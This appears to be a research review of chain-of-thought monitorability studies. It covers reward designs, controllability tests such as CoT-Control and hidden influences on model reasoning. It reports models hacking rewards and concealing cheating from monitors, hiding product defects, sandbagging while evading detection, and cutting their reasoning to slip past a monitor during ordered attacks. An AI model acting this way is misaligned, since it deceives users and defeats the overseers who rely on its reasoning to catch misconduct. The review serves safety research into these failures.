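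*DAPO* also reports that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a long attempt counts for less, and training did too little to discourage the gibberish. DAPO gives every token equal weight. It also adds a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to a full point at 20,480. DAPO has no KL penalty to offset this pressure toward shorter wording, although the pressure affects only very long attempts.

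Other developers keep a penalty. *LoongRL* (2025), a recipe for reasoning over long documents, sets β to 0.001, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. According to UK AISI, most openly described pipelines for leading models use a KL penalty or something close to it, including those for DeepSeek's models and for Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Companies with closed models have not said what they use. UK AISI argues that a company claiming not to train on the chain of thought should also disclose any KL penalty, because the penalty affects the chain of thought.

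### Predicting which rewards do harm

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will make a model harder to monitor. They divide the total reward into two parts:

R = R_out(x, o) + R_cot(x, z)

R_out depends only on the question and the output, and R_cot only on the question and the chain of thought. The researchers then ask whether a chain of thought that earns a high R_cot can also describe the reasoning that leads to a high R_out.

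The rewards are in conflict when a model cannot do well on both and still describe what it is doing, as when it earns reward for cheating on tests but loses reward for writing about cheating. They are orthogonal when the model can do well on both and still describe what it is doing. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still announce in capital letters that it is going to cheat. The rewards are aligned when a high R_cot requires reasoning that also improves the output, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a proof. The researchers expect conflict to damage monitorability, orthogonal rewards to leave it unchanged and aligned rewards to improve it.

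They tested this on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and keeping track of a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which led the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous for a reader to interpret. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier attempts to induce concealment failed.

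The framework explains several results. OpenAI's penalty for writing about cheating conflicted with the reward for passing tests, and the model learned to conceal its cheating. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language was orthogonal, since a model can describe a calculation entirely in English, and it reduced language mixing without much loss of performance. The reversed KL penalty was also orthogonal, because the model could write a clear solution and then add random tokens. The 50-token budget conflicted with any problem that needed more than 50 tokens of working, but the model lost accuracy rather than hiding its reasoning. This could be because conflicting rewards are hard to learn, especially for a small model.

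The experiments on output supervision fit the framework less well. Nothing scored the reasoning, so R_cot was zero, and the framework, read literally, predicts no harm. One could treat the spillover as an implicit R_cot, as UK AISI does with the KL penalty. The part of that penalty that falls on the reasoning acts like a reward for sounding like the reference model. This reward conflicts with the task reward when the best strategy is to cheat, but is harmless when the reference model would describe the best strategy anyway.

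Adding implicit rewards makes the framework more accurate but harder to use in advance. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole would classify the KL penalty as harmless, because the reference model reasons honestly and the developer expects the task to require honest reasoning. The developer would learn of the conflict only after the model had found the loophole, and by then the model's reasoning might no longer mention the loophole.

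Anwar, Bakker and colleagues describe a harder case in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on difficult mathematics problems with a flawed checker that accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and hinted at the flaw in the prompt. With only the task reward, the model learned to write what looked like an honest attempt, often with correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative number. Monitor accuracy dropped sharply. Something similar happened when they trained a related model to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and rewarded any translation with valid syntax. The model could earn the reward with a trivially true statement unrelated to the theorem.

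These cases had no separate output penalty to spill over. A likely explanation is that the cheats required no reasoning. Putting a minus sign in front of a number takes no working, so mentioning it would not have increased the reward, and the language prior favoured text that looked like ordinary mathematics. The Google DeepMind researchers say that their framework mainly concerns reasoning that the model needs to reach its output, so this kind of cheating falls largely outside it. The argument from necessity does not cover it either.

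### Training reasoning to be informative

If training can separate a model's reasoning from its output, it might also be able to reconnect them. Anwar and colleagues tried this using the mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much reading the chain of thought Z helps an observer who already knows the question X predict the output O.

They estimate it by having the model write several attempts at the same question and checking how well each output fits each chain of thought. For attempt i out of n, the reward is

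r_i = (1 / length of o_i) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one of them ends in a one-token answer. The model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 after the chain of thought that led to it, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the model gave the answer a probability of 0.8 after every chain of thought, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond what the question provides.

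Monitors usually want to know a particular property of the output, Y, such as whether the model cheated. Anwar and colleagues prove that access to the chain of thought can improve the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)). They also show that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Training raises the left side, but the increase may come entirely from the last term, which is information about the output unrelated to Y. For example, reasoning that helps predict a program's variable names would raise the score without revealing whether the program cheats.

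In practice, adding this reward helped. The researchers compared three kinds of training: with the task reward alone, with an added reward for avoiding detection by a monitor, and with the mutual-information reward on top of both. A judge model then scored the reasoning for coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, as Emmons and colleagues had done. Each cell gives coverage first:

| Training reward | Python programming | Mathematics | Lean translation |
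|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 / 4.00 | 2.13 / 3.97 | 0.98 / 4.00 |
| Task and evading the monitor | 1.67 / 4.00 | 3.27 / 3.95 | 0.97 / 4.00 |
| Task, evading the monitor and mutual information | 2.60 / 3.99 | 3.33 / 3.95 | 2.47 / 4.00 |

Legibility was nearly perfect in every case, even when the reasoning left out most of what led to the output, so a developer who tested only readability would have seen no problem. Coverage can also mislead. On the mathematics problems, it rose when the model learned to evade the monitor, even though the monitor became less accurate. Some of the rise may have come from the model cheating less often in that run, but a judge may also score a convincing false account as complete.

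A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it in the prompt how the reward worked. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of its reasoning, and the researchers conclude that such exploitation had little effect on the score. But the prompt clearly changed what the model wrote. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% when they told the model that the reward favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they explained the formula and how to exploit it.

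*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same measure in a separate training stage, with no task reward and no monitor. Anwar and colleagues changed the method so that it stops rewarding further improvement in the most informative quarter of the reasoning, which concentrates training on the rest. They also limited how much the model may change the outputs it gives after a particular chain of thought. Without that limit, the model could score well by inventing a private code in which particular phrases stand for particular outputs.

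They tried this new training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative after earlier training. One was GPT-OSS-120B, after a length penalty had cut its reasoning to about a third of its original length. On difficult science questions, its monitorability score, which combines legibility and coverage, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the loss in monitorability. The length penalty had also reduced accuracy on AIME from 78% to 59%, and the new training raised it to at most 64%, so the penalty had damaged the model's ability to solve the problems as well as its written reasoning.

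Another was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it to a monitor:

| | Before | After, with the limit | After, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Programs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

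Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheats that remained. The researchers combined the reasoning of one version with the code-writing of the other and found that the gain in correct programs came mainly from the new reasoning. The old model could already write correct code when given reasoning of that kind, but it had rarely produced such reasoning itself.

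The last model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer support agent. Invented documents had taught it to hide product defects and warned it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the new training, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

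The method also helped with models that no one had deliberately damaged. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of a model's reasoning predicted whether the response would be safe with a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, up from 61.3%. The model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, so better behaviour can't explain the gain. Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether such gains survive further training, or whether they extend to concealment that arises on its own in stronger models.

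This reward counts as direct pressure, because it scores the chain of thought and the researchers apply it only to the reasoning tokens. Unlike with the penalty OpenAI warned about, no monitor reads the text and no particular content loses reward, so the model has no specific phrase to avoid. In the Google DeepMind framework's terms, the reward is orthogonal to most tasks, since an accurate account of the reasoning can score well.

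But a fluent argument for option C that never mentions the professor's hint also predicts the answer very well, so it would earn a high reward, as an accurate account would. The training encourages reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answer, which is often enough to catch a cheat, but it doesn't require the model to write down why it chose that answer.

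## How well models can control what they write while reasoning, March to September 2026

The changes described so far came from training, but a model could also change its reasoning in response to its situation, for instance if the prompt reveals that a monitor will read it. Researchers study this by measuring CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its chain of thought. If models reason in ordinary language out of habit and need, they should struggle to write differently on request, and their reasoning should stay informative even when they have something to hide.

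A model with a strong habit of writing in its usual style would struggle to write in any other, such as only in capitals. A model that needed to write down intermediate results, such as that Aaron has 25 jewels, could do so just as usefully in capitals or in Spanish, but it could not solve the problem while writing about something else.

### The CoT-Control study

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities released a test called CoT-Control. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, it contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a programming problem, with one instruction about how to write the reasoning. The instruction might forbid the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem, require a given word after every sentence,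 or allow only lowercase letters. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

Researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and most followed fewer than 10% of instructions about their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 2.7% of these instructions but 61.9% of instructions about its final output. Across the models, the rate for final outputs ranged from 37.8% to 69.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

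The models failed to follow instructions that they understood. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation, it used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already," and then used it four more times. More capable models also tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning, even when told not to, and a monitor could easily spot these remarks.

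Controllability scores in the study ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek's R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some accounts give the highest score as 15.4%, which is correct for what OpenAI called "current frontier" models. That was GPT-5.2's score, according to Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), who studied controllability at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so OpenAI presumably no longer counted it as current.

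One of the study's researchers suspects that direct pressure on the reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet better at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and that more reinforcement learning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at it. If the newer Claude models learned readable wording by imitating the older ones, they don't seem to have learned the same control.

The study also measured what makes control easier or harder:

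- **Size:** In two families of openly available models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off.
- **Length:** Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- **Difficulty:** Models had less control on harder problems. The researchers also found that reasoning was less controllable when a model needed it to answer correctly, but they checked this only for Claude models.
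- **Reinforcement learning:** The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small model trained on mathematics, fell by more than a factor of ten during training.
- **Awareness:** Telling models that someone was monitoring or testing them raised scores by up to four percentage points.

An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new ones. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It called the test an early warning and began to report controllability in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

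### Why the scores were low

One possibility is that solving a hard problem leaves a model too little capacity to follow an unrelated instruction at the same time. The lower scores on longer reasoning seem to support this, but length alone could produce much of the effect. If a model has a probability s of breaking the instruction in any one sentence, the probability that a chain of n sentences complies is

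(1 − s)ⁿ

If each sentence has the same 1% chance of breaking the instruction (s = 1%), a chain of 50 sentences complies 61% of the time and a chain of 500 sentences 0.7% of the time. Harder problems usually lead to longer reasoning, so the apparent effect of difficulty may also be due to length.

An example from METR is more direct evidence that following an instruction can interfere with reasoning. When told to write "meow" between words, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, discussed doing so but never started. After some training in following such instructions, it wrote "meow" between words but no longer reasoned coherently. This is only one transcript, and the same training had mixed effects on accuracy overall.

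The evidence for habit as an explanation is stronger. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) examined how models begin their reasoning. Without any special instruction, Qwen3-32B gave the word "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as its first token, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gave it 99.52%. Starting with "Okay" immediately breaks an instruction to write in capitals, for example. Yet when an instruction called for a different start, the probabilities were still 99.40% and 98.48%.

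On four tasks of this kind, between 98% and 99% of the failed attempts broke the instruction at the first token. The instruction made acceptable first tokens more likely, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25%. When the researchers intervened on the opening token alone, average compliance over eight tasks rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. When they also gave the models examples, compliance reached 49.0% for Qwen3-32B and 37.4% for OLMo.

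The habit of opening with "Okay" probably doesn't come from the language prior that models acquire in pretraining. Human writing begins with "Okay" far less than 99.9% of the time, so the models more likely picked up the habit when they learned to reason. That would fit the fall in OLMo-3-7B's score during reinforcement learning, since training that makes reasoning more uniform also makes departures from it rarer. If so, a different training recipe might not produce the habit. A low score on such tasks may also be weak evidence about concealment, because a model can begin with "Okay" and still leave out its motive or invent a harmless one. Van Deventer and colleagues warn that these tests may therefore understate the control that models have later in the text.

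However, helping models past their usual opening did little to help them avoid a specified word. Van Deventer and colleagues also ranked 12 models on each task and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.61 among the six tasks that required an addition or a style, and was 0.74 between the two tasks that required leaving something out. It averaged −0.29 between the two groups, so models that were better at one kind of control tended to be slightly worse at the other.

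One possible reason omission is a separate skill is that a model may need the forbidden idea to solve the problem. But a model can often avoid a word and still use the idea. METR gave GPT-OSS-20B a physics problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and told it not to write "uncertainty". The model solved the problem by using the principle without naming it, and a physicist could still have followed the reasoning.

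The remaining explanation is that developers train models to follow instructions in their outputs but not in their reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian tested this by training four openly available models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One kind of instruction, writing in capitals, appeared in both the training examples and the test. Without it, the average gain was 5.0 percentage points instead of 5.9.

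The models are unlikely to have learned a new skill from so few examples, and Nishimura-Gasparian concludes that they already had some of the ability. But more than 90% of attempts still failed, so lack of practice is at most part of the explanation. Controllability had also risen in OpenAI's models without any known training of this kind, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that ordinary changes in training could raise controllability by accident.

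Reasoning models may also be worse at following instructions in general. Fu, Li and colleagues found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that training models to reason often made them follow instructions less well in mathematics, especially when they wrote at length. This could explain some of the drop during reinforcement learning, but it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions more than 20 times as often in its outputs as in its reasoning.

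That comparison rules out a general failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. An output is usually shorter than the reasoning before it, the model has already done most of the problem-solving by then, and developers train models to follow instructions in their outputs. Any of these differences could raise the score. A better test would have a model solve the same problems in its output, with reasoning turned off and working about as long as its usual chain of thought. Habit or training specific to the chain of thought would be the likelier cause of the low scores if control stayed high, and length or task difficulty would be likelier if control fell to a few percent.

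### The scores up to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a controllability score far above those of the two previous models. Earlier scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI measured them on chains of thought of different lengths:

| Model | Length of the chains of thought | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all lengths | 2.6% |
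| GPT-5.1 | all lengths | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | all lengths | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The two figures for GPT-5.2 show how much length matters. The figures at 10,000 characters come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, as The Decoder reported. The last three rows are the best evidence of a trend because they use the same range of lengths. The table as a whole doesn't show that control collapsed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Thinking, since the lengths differ across rows.

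The formula for length gives a rough idea of the size of the change. If each chain in the last three rows had 1,000 tokens and the risk of breaking the instruction was constant, the risk in any 100 tokens would be about 33% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5% for Astra. At that rate, Astra would still comply in only 0.7% of chains of 10,000 tokens. The real figure could be higher, because a model that fails mostly at the opening may rarely fail later. OpenAI reports that Astra can write very long chains of thought that meet complicated requirements. In a separate test, UK AISI found that Astra's control still diminished significantly as it reasoned for longer. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples in that test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

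Comparing chains of the same length does not ensure that the questions were equally hard. Astra tends to reason more briefly than its predecessors, so a 1,000-token chain from Astra may come from a harder question than an equally long one from GPT-5.5 Thinking. Harder questions should lower control, which would make Astra's lead more impressive, but Astra may find even those questions easy. OpenAI's figures cover only question-answering tasks, but it found that these scores closely tracked scores on the full test, and the increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction.

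In one of its examples, OpenAI told three models to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. GPT-5.5 Thinking discussed the instruction at some length and then broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly in symbols and also failed. Astra complied from the first word and wrote a short calculation that a reader could follow despite the odd capitals. All three models gave the right answer.

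In another example, the models had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

These examples test different things. In the physics problem, Astra changed the style of its reasoning but may still have needed the text to calculate. In the question about the official, the description of the desk didn't help Astra reach the answer, so it can't have needed written steps. A high score on the second kind of instruction therefore partly measures how many problems a model can solve without writing. OpenAI found that the increase in controllability was correlated with an increase in no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do when it must answer without written reasoning.

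OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the system card. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not the cause. It also found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models.

OpenAI's March conclusion was explicitly about the models of the time, so Astra's score does not refute it. But the March results also seemed to offer some hope, because reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning and developers were doing more of it. With Astra, the same general kind of training had the opposite effect. Habits that training creates can apparently weaken as training changes, so a low score for one model is poor evidence about the next. Nishimura-Gasparian had warned in April that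 low controllability might not be robust, though the cause in Astra's case may have nothing to do with the kind of training that METR tried.

### Following an instruction and hiding something

The instructions in CoT-Control specify exactly what a model should change in its reasoning. To hide a plan from a monitor without instructions, a model would need a reason to hide it, and would have to work out which parts of its reasoning were incriminating and omit or disguise them while still completing the task. Following an instruction to write in alternating capitals requires none of this, and a monitor could still easily read a plan written that way.

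Current models rarely have harmful aims of their own to conceal, so the researchers used instructions as a substitute. They argued that a model that can't avoid a single word is unlikely to manage anything subtler. This inference is reasonable when scores are low, though it depends on why they are low. A model that fails because it always starts with "Okay" might still manage subtler changes. High scores support much weaker conclusions, because succeeding at a simple task doesn't show that a model can do a harder one.

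Van Deventer and colleagues compared controllability with monitorability, using six of OpenAI's evaluations and the same 12 models. In one evaluation, a monitor had to identify which physics theorems a model had used. Models that were better at additions and changes of style were easier to monitor on this task, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Models that were better at omission were harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 for avoiding a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. The other evaluations showed weak or mixed relationships. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were just 12 models and most of the physics scores were close to the maximum. They still give some reason to report omission separately, since an overall controllability score could rise for reasons that have little to do with hiding information.

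OpenAI's tests of Astra measure concealment more directly. In one, OpenAI told models to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, and a monitor looked for signs of this in their reasoning. Telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored made little difference to how often the monitor caught it. But when OpenAI explicitly told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

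In a second test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target in a simulated computer system, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote less reasoning, and in some cases none. This is closer to unprompted hiding, although OpenAI had still ordered the attack. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all the successful attacks.

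Models can also leave things out of their reasoning even when they have little control over what they write there. The Qwen and Olmo models learned to cheat without mentioning it through training alone, with no instruction to conceal anything. A low controllability score would not have revealed this. OpenAI cautioned more generally in March that low controllability does not guarantee that reasoning is easy to monitor.

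## What a necessary chain of thought can still leave out, summer and autumn 2026

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues found that a patient's sex could influence a model's diagnosis in difficult medical cases without the written reasoning showing it, even when the model could not have made that diagnosis without writing. Many researchers explain unfaithful reasoning as rationalization, in which a model that already has an answer writes an explanation that may have little to do with how it chose that answer. The finding suggests that this explanation is incomplete, and that monitors cannot always rely on the reasoning even when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing.

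### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues replace the simple division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels, each including the requirements of the one before. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient, and a monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

At Level 0, the diagnosis may be easy enough for the model to make without writing anything, so its written reasoning might be a rationalization.

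At Level 1, the model needs written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but not to take age into account. For instance, it may first have to convert the laboratory results into familiar units. Once it has written down the converted results, it can adjust for age in a single forward pass without mentioning age in the text.

At Level 2, the influence of age depends on the written reasoning and can't be added separately. Age might slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else, or it might enter in a few isolated passes.

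Level 3 has a separate sublevel for each number m. At Level 3.m, the model has to spend at least m consecutive forward passes mainly on the patient's age.

The levels apply to misbehaviour too. A model may need long written reasoning to understand a programming task and realize that it can't solve it. But if it then cheats by copying the expected test results into its program, the cheat takes no planning, so the decision to cheat may be only at Level 1. A cheat that needed a long plan would be at Level 3.m.

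### A score for missing influences

To measure how much the reasoning leaves out, Bürger and colleagues compare a model's answers with and without one fact in the prompt, such as the patient's sex. They use three probabilities:

- p11 is the chance of the correct diagnosis when the prompt includes the fact and the model reasons in writing.
- p01 is the chance when the prompt leaves out the fact and the model reasons in writing.
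- p10 is the chance when the prompt includes the fact but the model has to answer immediately.

The fact then accounts for at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

If the fact makes the correct diagnosis less likely, R is zero. OpenAI used the same calculation for hints, and epidemiologists call it the excess fraction. Next, a judge model reads the chains of thought that led to the correct diagnosis and finds the share, a, that actually use the fact in their reasoning. The monitorability score is

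M = min(1, a / R)

Suppose a model makes the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20, so sex accounts for at least 20 of every 100 correct diagnoses. If only 1% of the chains of thought use the patient's sex, the score is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05.

For Level 1, Bürger and colleagues count a case only if p10 is below 0.01, which means the model almost never gives the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. This rules out rationalization, because the model had no correct answer to rationalize before it started writing.

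A chain of thought is expected to mention only the key factors behind an answer, so the score also depends on which facts count as key. Bürger and colleagues assume that a fact is key if it changes the chance of the correct answer by at least 8 percentage points, and they leave out cases with smaller effects. They acknowledge that a fact could have an effect this large just by tipping many close decisions, without being a key factor in any of them.

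The score doesn't penalize false claims of influence, so a model that claimed to have used every fact would score 1. OpenAI's g-mean² does penalize false alarms. Bürger and colleagues left out such a penalty because their experiment can show that a fact influenced some answers but can't show that it had no influence on a particular answer.

### The diagnosis experiments

Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that are hard to do without written reasoning and have enough possible answers to make a lucky guess unlikely. One task, based on real patient records, was to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses given 22 facts about the patient. Another was to diagnose simulated patients from a list of 48 possible illnesses. A third was to identify which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in, given eight facts such as height, age and country. They tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models, with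 Qwen3-8B as the main example.

To remove a fact, they deleted the words that stated it. They then sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of each question. They used half to decide whether the fact had a large enough effect and the other half to calculate the score. This avoids the kind of selection error that had distorted OpenAI's sandbagging results.

The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had to separate facts the model used from facts it only repeated. Many chains of thought begin by summarizing the patient's record, so a mention of "a 61-year-old male" in the first line didn't count. The judge agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. The human labelers counted a fact as used when the case was unclear, which makes missing influences harder to find.

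On the thyroid questions, two facts scored close to zero for Qwen3-8B even when the reasoning was necessary, meaning that the reasoning almost never used them. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers. A note on whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe, influenced at least 24%. On the simulated patients, sex and age also scored well below 1. Family history of anaemia and the Olympic host city scored below 1 too, but those results were not statistically significant.

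One of the published samples suggests how this might happen. A 61-year-old man had high levels of a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid is underactive. Qwen3-8B described his other main hormone levels as normal and correctly diagnosed a mild, compensated form of the condition. In a sample without the patient's sex, it described the same levels as low and gave the wrong diagnosis. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model might apply different normal ranges to men and women without writing this in its reasoning. One pair of samples can't establish this, since the model's answers vary by chance. A sample that included the man's sex but left out his age contained the same mistake.

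The thyroxine result is harder to interpret. In the published prompts, the note reads only that the patient "does not have a query about thyroxine use", which gives a doctor very little information. The sentence may have affected the answer because it repeated the word "thyroxine", not because of its meaning. Bürger and colleagues required an effect in more than five cases, which rules out an accident of wording in one prompt. But the same sentence appeared in many prompts and could have had the same accidental effect in each. Such an influence still matters to anyone who relies on the diagnosis, but it is very different from a hidden plan.

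All these behaviours were harmless, and the largest model had only 31 billion parameters. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of high-end processor time, which made larger models too expensive to test.

### When the influence entered

These results establish a failure at Level 1. The model might still have worked out most of the diagnosis in writing and then adjusted for sex in its last step. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that Qwen3-8B had written without knowing the patient's sex. They stopped each one at 20 points, made the model answer immediately, and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they added the patient's sex to the prompt. They left the text so far and the model's stored internal values for it unchanged, so the model had only one forward pass to use the new fact.

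The resulting change in the answer is the direct effect. It was about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. For example, if knowing the patient's sex raised the chance of the correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points overall, adding that information at the end would raise the chance by only about 0.7 points. When the researchers kept the text fixed but let the model recompute its internal values, the figures were about 8% and 22%.

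Most of the influence therefore seems to have acted earlier, by changing the reasoning itself, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. A single word could be enough to change the reasoning. If knowing the patient's sex made the model write "normal" instead of "low", everything after that might follow from that word. The influence would then have passed through the text, as the argument from necessity predicts, but a monitor reading one chain of thought would see only that the model had called a hormone level normal. It could detect the influence only by comparing many chains from prompts that did and didn't state the patient's sex.

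The test may understate what a model can do in a single pass, because once the text favours one diagnosis strongly enough to settle the answer, one extra fact may not change it. Bürger and colleagues chose the earliest point at which the answer was settled to reduce this problem, but there were only 20 points per chain, so the model could have settled somewhat earlier than the test detected. The follow-up covered just one diagnosis, with 13 patient cases for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query.

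### Why the 2025 result was more encouraging

Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models struggled to hide necessary reasoning, but Duzan and Stickland (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that acting on the hidden influence in those experiments required several steps of arithmetic. A model that has to calculate what a hint means before following it will probably write out the calculation. Bürger and colleagues think those experiments very likely reached Level 3.m, whereas a model can take a patient's sex into account without any such calculation.

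*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reproduced the 2025 result in all eleven models it tested, and none had learned to get around it. But whether a model needed to write out its reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Developers therefore can't assume that what one model needs to write down, another will too, and have to test each model separately.

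Bürger and colleagues propose that at Level 3.m, reasoning becomes monitorable once m is large enough. They make exceptions for models whose developers trained the reasoning directly, models with strong control over what they write, and models whose reasoning is illegible. They haven't tested this hypothesis or said how large m would have to be. The exception for control may already matter, given how often GPT-6 Astra follows instructions about its reasoning.

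### Influences that no one asks the model to hide

Most tests of monitoring tell a model to hide something or give it a reason to. Duzan and Stickland compared such tests with ones in which the influence simply appears in the prompt. For example, a user choosing between two flights might mention in passing that people have criticized one airline's treatment of its workers. In a matched version, the user tells the model to act on that detail and hide that it did. They counted cases in which the detail changed the model's behaviour and checked how often a monitor noticed its influence in the reasoning.

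They tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task: making everyday choices, rating things such as essays and job applicants, answering very hard multiple-choice questions, and writing programs for which the models could pick the software library. In the multiple-choice task, the influence came from worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, rather than from a remark.

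| Task | Caught when told to conceal | Caught when mentioned in passing | Caught in passing, with a prompt to stay on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 60% | 5% in six models, 75% in Grok 3 Mini | not tested |
| Programming | 94% | 93% | 57% |

On everyday choices and multiple-choice questions, the monitor did much better when the model was told to hide the influence. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, as models in the CoT-Control study tended to do with the instructions they were trying to follow. A casual remark leaves no such evidence, so tests that instruct a model to deceive may make monitoring look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

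The last column shows the results after Duzan and Stickland added an instruction that a developer might use to reduce bias, such as to focus on price, timing and other practical matters. On everyday choices, the models changed their answers almost as often as before, but the monitor caught only 5% of the changes, so the instruction mostly hid the bias. On other tasks, the reasoning sometimes discussed the detail but dismissed it as irrelevant.

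On OpenAI's g-mean² measure, the influences mentioned in passing scored 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for multiple choice and 0.81 for programming. OpenAI's own set of tests averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers in this study also told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, an advantage that a real monitor might lack. But three of the seven models were Claude models, and the monitor could read only a summary of their reasoning, so some of the influences it missed may have been in the full text.

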